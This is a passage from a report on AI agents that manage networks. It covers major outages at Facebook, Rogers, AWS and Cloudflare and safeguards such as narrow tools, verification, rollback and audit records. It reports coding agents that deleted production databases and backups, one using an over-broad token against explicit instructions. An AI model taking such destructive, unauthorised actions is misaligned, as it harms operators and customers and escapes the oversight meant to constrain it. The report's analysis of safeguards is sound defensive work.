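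The results are more alike where the work is more alike. At ShowNet, engineers approved of 59% of the rated troubleshooting answers, while GPT-5 identified the right cause in 55% of NIKA's incidents. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, since the models and measures differ. But neither result would justify letting a model repair a working network without checks.

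## Outages caused by network automation

Checks on changes can also fail, as they did in three very large outages, one each at Facebook, the Canadian operator Rogers and Amazon Web Services (AWS). None involved a language model. In each, a routine change or conventional software disabled a critical system within minutes, and engineers needed hours to restore service. An agent that helps manage a network would work alongside the same kind of software and rely on similar checks.

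### Facebook, October 2021

A private backbone of fibre-optic cables connects Facebook's data centres. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command intended to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected all of it. According to Facebook (2021), a tool that audits such commands failed to stop this one because of a bug.

An automatic safety rule then made the outage worse. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. If one of Facebook's DNS servers couldn't reach the data centres, it withdrew the routes that other networks used to find it. This is sensible when one site loses its connection, because users can go to another. With the whole backbone down, every site withdrew its routes, so the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook's DNS servers, although they were still running. The outage lasted about six hours, according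 to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers carried its mobile and fixed-line traffic over one core network, which it was upgrading in seven phases. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, during the sixth phase, staff tidying up router configurations deleted a filter. The filter had kept the internet's full list of routes out of the protocol that Rogers' routers used among themselves. Without the filter, the list flooded the core routers, which ran out of memory and processing capacity. By 4:58 the core had failed. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many couldn't call emergency services.

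Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, reports that the outage ended at 7:00 the next morning, about 26 hours after it began. It found that Rogers could have prevented the failure by limiting the number of routes its core routers would accept.

Rogers had also made the change without laboratory testing or senior approval because an algorithm rated it low risk. Rogers had initially rated the upgrade as high risk, but the algorithm lowered the rating as earlier phases succeeded. Those phases involved a different kind of change, so their success was weak evidence that this one was safe. The evidence would have been weak even if all the phases had been alike, because if each had a 10% chance of causing an outage, the first five would all succeed 59% of the time.

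### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Many AWS services depend on the database service DynamoDB. Two programs, the planner and the enactor, keep DynamoDB's DNS records up to date. The planner produces plans that list which servers should receive traffic, and three independent copies of the enactor write these plans into DNS. Before an enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

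On the night of 19 October 2025, one enactor was unusually slow. The steps below follow AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, except that the plan numbers are invented.

| Step | Slow enactor | Fast enactor | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that plan 10 is newer than plan 9 | Has not started | 9 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying delayed updates | Applies plan 20 | 20 |
| 3 | Writes plan 10, relying on its earlier check | Starts deleting very old plans | 10 |
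| 4 | Takes no further part | Deletes plan 10 | None |

The database's main address no longer pointed to any server. The deletion had also left the system in a state that no enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

The slow enactor's check was correct at step 1 but out of date by step 3, much like the expired decisions in Belter and Głąbowski's theory. A second check just before writing would have made the error less likely. To rule it out, the software would have to compare the plans and write the new one as a single operation, so that nothing could change in between.

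Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours because the database failure had caused other problems. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a lease with each server every few minutes, and it needs the database to do this. During the failure, leases expired. When the database returned, the system had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no recovery procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited new work and restarted some of the machines, which cleared the queues.

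The next problem was a backlog of network settings. New servers went into service before their settings arrived, so they failed their health checks. Software then removed healthy capacity as well. Engineers switched off this automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

The rule behind it had the same weakness as the one on Facebook's DNS servers. Removing an unhealthy part protects a network if the other parts are healthy, but if a shared fault makes many parts look unhealthy at once, the rule can remove capacity the network needs. AWS plans to limit how much capacity its software can remove in this way.

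### Loss of management access

AWS's engineers could still work on their systems, although some important internal tools also depended on the database and didn't recover until about 1:15 a.m. Engineers at Facebook and Rogers had a harder task because they relied on the failed networks for management access.

Facebook's normal connection to its data centres and its separate emergency connection were both down. The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools that engineers use to investigate outages. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where security measures meant to stop intruders slowed them down. The company still considers better everyday security worth the slower recovery. Once the backbone was working, engineers brought services back gradually, because a surge in demand for power could have caused new failures. They had practised this in drills, though never for the loss of the whole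 backbone.

Rogers' management network ran over the failed core, and its operations centre had no backup link from another company. Staff also relied on Rogers' own phone and internet services to talk to each other. Nearly five hours into the outage, the company sent SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites. Engineers couldn't initially read the failed routers' error logs and took about 14 hours to find the cause. They had made several changes that night, so they couldn't easily tell which one to reverse. They also looked first at the core routers instead of the distribution routers that were flooding them.

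An agent would probably have lost its telemetry and its connection to the routers too, and its language model if that ran in a distant data centre. An operator that wants an agent's help in a major outage therefore needs independent connections for all of these. But a backup connection with write access would also give a mistaken or deceived agent another way to damage the network.

### Two incidents at Cloudflare

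Access and blast radius can greatly affect how long an outage lasts. In January 2026, automation at the internet company Cloudflare removed a condition from several filters on a router in Miami. As at Rogers, this let through far too many routes, in this case to other companies' networks. Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, report that an operator reversed the change by hand after 25 minutes. The mistake congested some links and disrupted some traffic, but it affected only one router, which staff could still reach. The two faults also differed in other ways, so access and blast radius may not fully explain the difference between Cloudflare's 25 minutes and Rogers's 26 hours.

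Cloudflare had a longer outage the next month. A new clean-up program was supposed to request a list of address ranges awaiting deletion, but it left one field blank. The server treated this as a request for every range that customers had brought to Cloudflare, and the program began deleting them. By the time an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, about 1,100 ranges, a quarter of the total, had disappeared from the internet. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, give the duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, although their timeline shows an hour less.

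Recovery took most of that time. Some customers could restore their routes themselves, but others had also lost settings that Cloudflare had to send to all its machines again. Cloudflare had written the program to replace a risky manual process.

### What an agent might have changed

Each of the four capabilities that make agents hard to assure could have helped in these outages or made them worse.

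| Capability | Possible help | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting intent | Noticing that Facebook's command to assess capacity would disconnect the backbone | Misreading a request and writing a similar command |
| Learned policy | Suggesting a way to clear AWS's queues when no procedure existed | Choosing a repair that adds to the load |
| General tools | Comparing recent changes at Rogers with the routers' logs, if it could reach them | Making a bad change on many routers before anyone notices |
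| Persistent memory | Recalling a recovery method that had worked before | Treating the sixth phase at Rogers as safe because the first five had succeeded |

An agent would probably have been most useful at Rogers, as a reviewer of the change. Engineers already regard changes to route filters as high risk, so a model that read the proposed change might well have flagged it. But a simple rule requiring a laboratory test for every such change would have been enough. AWS had even less need for a language model, because the missing check only had to compare the ages of two plans.

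The benefit of an agent during recovery is harder to judge. An agent with access to the logs might have shortened the 14-hour search at Rogers, but agents' mistakes in CTBench suggest that it might also have misled the engineers.

Rogers' reliance on past experience had both benefits and risks. After an outage in April 2021, the company learned to reconnect phones gradually to avoid overloading the network, which made the 2022 recovery smoother. But its risk algorithm gave weight to earlier successes without accounting for how the next change differed.

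Cisco and the operator Swisscom recreated a past outage on a digital twin, and Cisco's agents identified the misconfiguration that had caused it. This is some evidence that agents can catch a bad change before deployment, but the team already knew that the configuration was bad. A better test would mix bad changes with hundreds of harmless ones and count the false alarms, because engineers may ignore a reviewer that raises too many.

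The published accounts leave some questions about the original outages unanswered. Communications of the ACM points out that Facebook did not disclose the command, the audit tool or the bug, so outsiders can't judge whether a model would have recognised the danger. The public version of the Rogers review omits many technical details, and the reviewers couldn't determine whether automatic rollback would have helped. The Pragmatic Engineer criticised AWS's summary for not explaining why the outage took so long to resolve. AWS's timeline shows how the time was spent, but not whether a different team, or an agent, could have worked faster.

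### Agents that damaged production systems

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which provides software for rental businesses. The agent, which used the programming tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, meant for testing changes. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account Techzine reports, the agent had a problem with credentials and tried to solve it on its own. It used an access token that was intended for a limited purpose but gave it broad permissions on the company's cloud platform. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

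Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked it to. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) emphasises people's decisions, including granting excessive access and relying on a fragile backup strategy. These explanations are compatible, because the agent deleted the data despite its instructions but could do so only because the token allowed it, and better backups would have limited the loss.

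The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Claude Code deleted production infrastructure and backups during a server migration.

The cause of an incident at AWS in December 2025 is disputed. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a system for 13 hours, according to GeekWire's summary of the report. Amazon blames user error in the form of a misconfigured role that gave the wrong access, and argues that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also says the incident affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries.

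Amazon's explanation shows how the tool could have had permission to delete the environment, but not why it would have done so. An engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a less drastic repair. Amazon has a commercial reason to blame the permissions because it sells Kiro, and readers can't question the newspaper's anonymous sources. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, which is reasonable whichever account is right.

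The newspaper reported a second incident. According to The Decoder, it involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon denies that the incident affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

None of these agents was managing a communication network. A web and news search in December 2026 found no published case of an agent causing a network outage, though there may be unpublished ones. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* discusses whether operators can trust agents, but its example of unexpected behaviour comes from an Australian government portal.

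### Mechanisms and rates

The outages of November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and other organisations are not evidence of damage by agents. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government and several of the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI and agents had not caused its outage.

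Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports more ordinary causes: a newly installed router flooded the air traffic control network, and Microsoft blamed a software defect combined with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity. AI may have contributed indirectly to some outages by finding more software flaws for engineers to patch. Microsoft's November security release addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier.

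Case reports are good evidence of how systems can fail. The AWS report alone shows that the result of a correct check can go out of date before a program acts on it. But investigators mostly write about changes that cause serious trouble, so their reports don't show how often Facebook's audit tool had stopped a dangerous command, or how many changes Rogers' algorithm had rated correctly.

Collecting more cases does not show how often agents cause damage, because the rate also depends on how many changes they make. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. If agents had made a million changes to production systems in that time, the rate would be about one case per 5,300 changes, but if they had made a billion, it would be about one per 5.3 million. To estimate the rate, operators would have to record every change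 an agent attempts, including the harmless ones and those that a gate rejects.

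## Safeguards tested and required

An operator can put several safeguards between an agent's proposal and the working network. Suppose a company runs 20 clinics, each with its own router and access list. An operator asks an agent to let patients at home reach the booking server while keeping the visitor Wi-Fi blocked. The safeguards would apply to the agent's change in this order.

| Safeguard | Problem it can catch or correct | Problem it can miss |
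|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The agent tries to change a hospital's router | It writes a bad rule on a clinic's router |
| Policy check | The change would take place during opening hours | A permitted change does the wrong thing |
| Configuration verification | The rule would let visitors reach the payment server | The agent misread the request but broke no invariant |
| Trial on a digital twin | The new traffic would overload a link | The twin's data is out of date |
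| Human approval | The rule isn't what the clinics wanted | The proposal is wrong but plausible |
| Staged rollout | One make of router misapplies the rule | The affected clinic is last in line |
| Check after the change | Patients still can't open the booking page | Nobody measures the service that broke |
| Rollback | Staff lose access after the change | The harm is already done |
| Audit record | Nobody knows who approved the change | The agent acted through an unlogged route |

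Researchers have tested some of these safeguards with language-model agents. Others come from older systems, and we can only infer that they will work as well with agents.

### Permissions and narrow tools

Permissions limit an agent only if software enforces them, and often it doesn't. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the rule files that agents load into their prompts, which found that between 84% and 96% of the security rules in those files had no matching control in the surrounding software.

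An operator can also restrict the form of an agent's actions. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent with different interfaces to an emulated network. With a raw shell, the agent could run any command on a router. A bounded interface accepted only configuration commands and let the agent restore a saved snapshot. Another version added a list of forbidden destructive commands. With a typed interface, the agent made a structured request for a service, and ordinary software worked out the commands, checked the result and undid any partial change.

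In the harder task, the agent had to add two sites to a customer's live 25-site network, move two and remove one. With the shell, it failed all six times and used all 40 permitted steps. With the typed interface, it succeeded all six times in three steps. In an easier task without the typed interface, it succeeded in 4 of 20 runs with the shell, 7 with the bounded interface and 11 with the list of forbidden commands. Those differences could be due to chance.

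This is good evidence that a narrow tool makes an agent more reliable at the job the tool was built for. It doesn't show that narrow tools are safer, because no run damaged another customer's service, even with the raw shell. Bracciale and colleagues attribute the lack of damage to the network, which kept each customer's routes separate, and to the agents' habit of giving up when stuck. The sample is also small. After *n* runs without damage, the 95% upper limit on the damage rate is about 3/*n*, or 3.4% for all 88 runs. Their target is about one damaging run in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 runs without damage to support.

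The typed interface had other advantages, including a tested recipe for each change, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of limiting the agent. A narrow tool also can't make a change that its designers didn't foresee. Even so, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that teams in other industries cope with unreliable agents mainly by restricting the agents' autonomy and surroundings.

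### Policy checks and configuration verification

A policy check compares an action with written rules about who may change what, and when. The gate that blocked every unsafe call in NetInjectBench was a policy check, but it would have let through a harmful change that had a valid approval.

Configuration verification examines the network that would result from a proposed change. Batfish does this before deployment. VeriFlow does it while the network is running, by sitting between a controller and its switches and checking each new forwarding rule. It recalculates only for the packets that the rule affects.

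Four properties cover most of what operators want to verify, according to Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. For a network state *x*, a source *s*, a destination *d* and a class of traffic *c*, they are:

| Property | Meaning | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Reach(*s*, *d*, *c*) | Traffic arrives without being dropped or looping | Patients at home can open the booking page |
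| Isolate(*s*, *d*, *c*) | Reach is false | Visitors can't reach the payment server |
| Waypoint(*s*, *d*, *w*, *c*) | Traffic arrives and passes through *w* | Outside traffic goes through the firewall |
| LoopFree(*s*, *c*) | The path never repeats a node | No packet circles between two routers |

A verifier can prove such a property only for its own model of the network, so the proof may not hold for the real network if the configuration files are stale or a router has a bug. In the laboratory, researchers have used Batfish with language models to score repairs in Cornetto and to check new rules in Clarify. MeshAgent applies its own invariants to programs written by a language model. Most of the evidence that verifiers are reliable comes from earlier work on configurations that people wrote.

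A verifier may also have no test for the part of the configuration that changed. Bilal and colleagues suggest a risk score for a proposed change Δ:

Risk(Δ) = α Blast(Δ) + β Novelty(Δ) + γ(1 − Coverage(Δ)).

Blast estimates how much of the network the change could affect, Novelty measures how far it differs from changes known to be safe, and Coverage measures how thoroughly tests exercise the changed lines. Suppose each weight is 1, the blast term is 0.05 and the novelty term is 0.1. With coverage of 0.9, the risk is 0.25. If the change also touches untested lines and coverage falls to 0.2, the risk rises to 0.95, and a gate with a limit of 0.5 would block the change.

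The operator chooses the weights and the limit, and nobody has yet shown which values work. But a score with a novelty term could have helped at Rogers, where the sixth phase of the upgrade differed from the earlier ones.

### Forecasts from a digital twin

In the management loop's notation, a digital twin approximates *f*(*x*, *a*), the next state of the network. This forecast can't establish whether the action is acceptable.

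Suppose the twin forecasts that the new rule will bring 450 connections a minute to the booking server, which can handle 500. The clinics might still want to wait, because a vaccination campaign starts tomorrow or another team is about to take half of the server's capacity offline. Belter and Głąbowski therefore treat permission to act as a separate question from the forecast. To grant or refuse permission, a gate needs a limit, a policy and current information about other planned changes.

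The limit also has to allow for errors in the forecast. If the real load can be 20% above the forecast, a forecast of 450 could mean a real load of 540. To keep the load below 500, the gate should accept forecasts only up to about 416.

Agents have used digital twins in Chergui and colleagues' simulated negotiations and in Cisco and Swisscom's reconstruction of an outage. Neither test shows how often a twin would approve a harmful change to a working network. That depends partly on how quickly the twin is updated when the network changes, and Belter and Głąbowski list synchronisation among the important difficulties in deploying twins.

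### Whether reviewers catch wrong proposals

Bilal and colleagues want the person approving a change to see a fixed set of information instead of a conversation with the agent. It would contain the exact change, its preconditions, the results of the checks, the rollout plan, the rollback conditions and links to the evidence. For the clinics, the reviewer could see where the new rule goes in each list and confirm that the rule blocking visitors stays above it.

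There is hardly any direct evidence on whether reviewers catch wrong proposals from network agents. The survey found no study that focused on how well people perform with an operational agent over a long period. Some large studies asked the engineers responsible for an incident whether a model's diagnosis seemed correct or readable. Their answers don't show how often they would approve a false diagnosis that seemed correct. Older research on automation gives reasons for concern, including fatigue, time pressure and misplaced trust, but no error rate for this job.

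An operator could measure how often reviewers catch wrong proposals by planting some in a sandbox, where approval has no effect on customers. If reviewers caught 16 out of 20, the estimate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 94%. The planted errors would need to be rare, because a reviewer who expects every second proposal to be wrong will look harder than one who sees a single wrong proposal a month.

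Counting human approval as a strong safeguard would be unwise until someone runs such tests. Approval is still useful for catching mistakes about intent, because a verifier can check only the properties it was given, not whatever else the clinics wanted. Bilal and colleagues also recommend logging approvals, modifications, rejections and emergency bypasses separately. A log of 500 consecutive approvals, each made within five seconds, would suggest that nobody was reading the proposals.

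### Staged rollout and checks after the change

In a staged rollout, the agent's change reaches a small part of the network first. The company might start with one clinic, add four more after half an hour and then add the other 15. A rule that locked out staff would affect one clinic instead of 20.

The first stage reveals a fault only if it includes a clinic whose router has that fault. If one router in 20 would mishandle the rule, a single clinic chosen at random has a 5% chance of exposing the problem, and the first five clinics have a 25% chance. Starting with one router of each make would probably work better.

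The order of changes also matters within a stage. Suppose an old configuration sends traffic from router B through router A, and a new one sends it from A through B. If A changes first, packets loop between the two until B changes, even though both configurations are correct. Bilal and colleagues therefore require the invariants to hold at every moment of the rollout, much as NetArena checks safety at every step.

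Software should then measure the result without relying on the agent's report, as EvidenceNet does with its completion check. It also has to decide when to reverse the change. Bilal and colleagues give a hypothetical test with 20 harmful rollouts and 20 healthy ones. If the software reverses 18 of the harmful rollouts and 2 of the healthy ones, it catches 90% of the harmful rollouts and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. Both rates should be reported, because software that reversed every healthy rollout and no harmful one would also reverse half of all rollouts.

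### STRATUS and the value of undo

Unusually detailed evidence on rollback comes from STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a system that repairs cloud services. It divides the work among agents for detection, diagnosis, repair and undo. Only the repair and undo agents can change anything, and only one of them can do so at a time. A fixed program decides which agent runs next.

STRATUS scores the severity of a fault in system state *s* as

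μ(*s*) = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*,

where *A* is the number of alerts, *V* the number of broken service agreements, *L* the number of unhealthy machines and the *w*'s are weights. Before a repair, the software records the state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the severity is no higher than before, the change stays. Otherwise the undo agent works backwards through a list of the commands and restores each affected part. This agent follows a mechanical procedure and leaves nothing to a language model's judgement.

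Chen and colleagues prove that no completed attempt leaves the system worse than it was at the start, provided that undo restores the earlier state exactly and nothing else writes to the system in the meantime. The proof compares only the states at the start and end of an attempt, but customers would also experience the states in between. In one of their examples, a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before undo brings it back to 15.

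The score can also hide that a repair has replaced one problem with another. If all alerts have the same weight, a repair that clears three trivial alerts and causes two serious ones would stay in place.

The researchers tested the system with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems in emulated cloud applications.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Retry after undoing the failed attempt | 9 | 812 s |
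| Retry without undoing it | 3 | 1,222 s |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 s |

Besides limiting damage, undo let the agent try again from a known state. Without it, retrying solved only one extra problem. STRATUS solved 69% of these problems, and the best comparison agent solved 46%.

The results on a second benchmark are less convincing. STRATUS solved 9 of the 18 problems, but it solved 8 of those 9 by restarting software, which happened to remove the artificial fault. Chen and colleagues accept that restarting might not fix a lasting fault such as a bad configuration.

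The assumption that nothing else makes changes is also hard to defend in a telephone network. STRATUS can lock out its own agents, but not an engineer or an energy-saving program that changes the same router through another system. Restoring the earlier state could then erase those changes.

### Actions that cannot be undone

STRATUS refuses commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones. If the agent asks to delete a file, for example, the software moves it to a backup volume. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that changes to an application's own data and effects on outside systems are harder to undo.

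Network changes have effects of both kinds.

| Action | What rollback can restore | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Sending traffic down a bad path | The old route | Lost packets and failed emergency calls |
| Deleting customer data and its backups | The empty database | The data |
| Sending private records to an outsider | The earlier permissions | Secrecy |
| Moving a running service | Perhaps its old location | Sessions that broke during the move |
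| Sending a message to customers | Nothing, though a correction can follow | The customers' earlier decisions |

If a change cuts the agent's own connection to a router, the agent can no longer send the command to undo it. NETCONF has an optional feature called confirmed commit, in which the router applies the change but restores the old configuration if no confirmation arrives before a timer runs out. Engineers have long used this with scripts and manual changes. Bracciale and colleagues include it in their range of interfaces but haven't tested an agent with it.

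The agent may also need restoring after a failed attempt. Deleting the attempt from its conversation may not remove every trace, because the server running the model may keep intermediate calculations from the deleted text. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit in which these remnants changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the stored calculations solved the problem every time.

### Audit records for long runs

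An audit record helps an operator work out afterwards why an agent acted, who authorised the action and whether a rollback was complete. These records commonly contain the agent's prompts and tool calls, but they may still omit the cause of a failure. Suppose the clinic operator's instruction to keep visitors blocked appears at step 1. At step 40, the program shortens the conversation to a summary that leaves out the instruction. At step 60, the agent gives visitors access. The record shows that call, but an investigator has to compare the full text with the summary to find where the instruction was lost.

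Such losses appear to be common. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which methods for shortening conversations kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. They also cite a study in which researchers replayed existing agent logs through a monitor and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included times. Without those fields, software can't tell whether an approval came before or after a change.

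Shah and Kathrotia's proposed system writes a record whenever information moves, for instance when the agent reads a log, shortens its context, saves a memory, acts or rolls back. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so the hashes no longer match if someone alters or deletes a record. The agent has no permission to write to the store that holds these records.

In 240 test runs with planted faults, the system located the original causes and caught violations that ordinary logs missed. Its fixed checks took microseconds. However, as in EvidenceNet, the router's report can be inaccurate even if its hash matches. The system also can't record actions taken through unlogged routes, and it doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the program around the agent.

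### An assurance contract for one task

Operators need to decide which safeguards a particular agent must pass. Bilal and colleagues propose doing this with an operational assurance contract for each rung on a ladder of autonomy. The rungs are a read-only assistant, an analyst that investigates with tools, a planner that can make limited changes, and a closed-loop controller that acts continuously. In its simplest form, rung *k* is

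*A*ₖ = (read tools, write tools, gates),

and the agent must have no way around the gates. The full contract is

*C*ₖ = (*T*ₖ, *R*ₖ, *G*ₖ, *U*ₖ, *B*ₖ),

where *T*ₖ is the set of tools, *R*ₖ the required evidence, *G*ₖ the gates, *U*ₖ the rules for rollout, rollback and audit, and *B*ₖ the budget. The tools include a group for drafting changes, so an agent can have permission to propose a rule without permission to install it.

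An invented contract for the clinics, at the third rung, might look like this.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Read tools | Fetch the access lists and traffic counters of the 20 clinic routers |
| Proposal tools | Draft one rule and its position; run Batfish on the result |
| Write tools | Insert the approved rule or remove it again; no other changes |
| Required evidence | Copies of all 20 lists, less than five minutes old; the operator's answer about visitors |
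| Gates | Clinics closed; visitors isolated from the booking and payment servers; approval by a named engineer |
| Rollout | One clinic for 30 minutes, then four, then 15 |
| Rollback | Remove the rule within 60 seconds if staff lose access or visitors gain it |
| Audit | Record the evidence, approval, commands, results and times in a store the agent can't edit |
| Budget | 60 queries, three hours and one failed attempt, then hand over to a person |

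A run satisfies the contract if the agent collected all the evidence, stayed within the budget, passed the gates before every change and followed the rollout and audit rules. An investigator can check this from the record. If the agent reads "approval already given" in a ticket, the text has no effect, because the gate checks a separate system for the engineer's approval.

The contract can't be more reliable than the software that enforces it. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites a study of 409 fixed bugs in five multi-agent frameworks, which found that only 47% of the fixes to model integration came with tests. Bilal and colleagues present the contract as a design template and have not tested an implementation.

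### Less evidence for agents with more authority

The same survey examined whether evidence of an agent's safety grows with its authority. It covers 185 sources published up to August 2026, but only 13 describe a working system built on a language model.

| Rung | Systems | Where researchers evaluated them |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | 1 | In connection with production |
| Analyst | 7 | Five in connection with production, one in a controlled setting, one as an early live prototype |
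| Planner with limited changes | 5 | One in an operational case, four in controlled settings |
| Closed-loop controller | 0 | None |

None of the 13 evaluations covered the whole sequence of proposing a change, verifying it independently, carrying it out and rolling it back. None demonstrated an independently assessed rollback mechanism. There is therefore less evidence as agents gain write authority, even though operators need it most then.

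The pattern is plausible, but the counts are small. The survey's team did not have two people independently screen and classify each source, and companies may have unpublished tests. A lack of published evidence doesn't show that the agents are dangerous.

### Recommendations to operators

The mobile operators' alliance NGMN published its report on agents in autonomous networks on 11 August 2026. It gives the alliance's current view and creates no legal duties. NGMN considers agents a likely route to "trusted Level 4" networks, but only after large changes to architecture, standards, security, operations and governance.

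InfoCom's *NGMN* (2026) lists the mechanisms that the alliance regards as necessary: governance, trust, policy compliance, observability, explainability, operational safety, determinism, assurance, cybersecurity and cost control. Determinism is difficult to achieve because a language model can respond differently to the same fault on different occasions. Operators can probably achieve it only in the software around the model, for instance with gates that always return the same decision on the same proposal.

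According to Fierce Network's *NGMN*, operators need to identify which agent did what, give each agent the least access it needs and keep a traceable history of its operations. NGMN also expects live networks to need tighter controls than trials. These recommendations fit the results of the attack experiments, which showed what an agent with excessive permissions can do.

An earlier NGMN paper from 2026 sets out five levels of adoption. At the fourth level, agents start to correct faults without human intervention, subject to safety policies and rollback, according to Corriere Comunicazioni's *Agentic AI*. Computer Weekly's *AI-driven operating model key to cloud-native, autonomous networks* adds that the paper links each level to the maturity of an operator's cloud systems and the skills of its staff.

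Daws (2026), in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*, reports that TM Forum gave similar advice in September, urging operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions. According to TelecomTV, the aim is for operators to be able to prove what an agent did, why it did it and whether it stayed within its limits, rather than rely on trust.

NGMN's chairman, Laurent Leboucher of Orange, said operators would have to take controlled risks as they learn, with safeguards and human intervention where necessary. Guangyi Liu of China Mobile, an NGMN board member, called for shared test environments and for evidence about how agents behave. Shared tests would help fill the gap that Bilal and colleagues found.

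### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, unlike the NGMN report, is binding. It treats an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it to be a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public communication networks. The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or people's health and safety, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. One example is a fire-alarm control system in a cloud data centre.

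Many network agents may therefore fall outside this category. An agent that tunes routes to save energy probably would not be a safety component, and systems intended only for cybersecurity are also excluded. An agent that shuts down overheating equipment probably would be a safety component. It is less clear whether an agent that keeps emergency calls working during a fault would count, and an operator would need legal advice on that.

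The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must manage risks, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible, including a way to stop the system safely. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. An operator that builds its own agent could have both sets of duties. The Act does not specifically require staged rollout, a digital twin or rollback of network changes, so those remain recommendations even for a high-risk agent.

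These duties do not yet apply. The 2026 amendments moved their start date for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Other laws already apply to operators, including the EU's NIS2 Directive. Through national legislation, it requires providers of public networks to manage security risks and report significant incidents, whether an agent, a script or an engineer changed the network.
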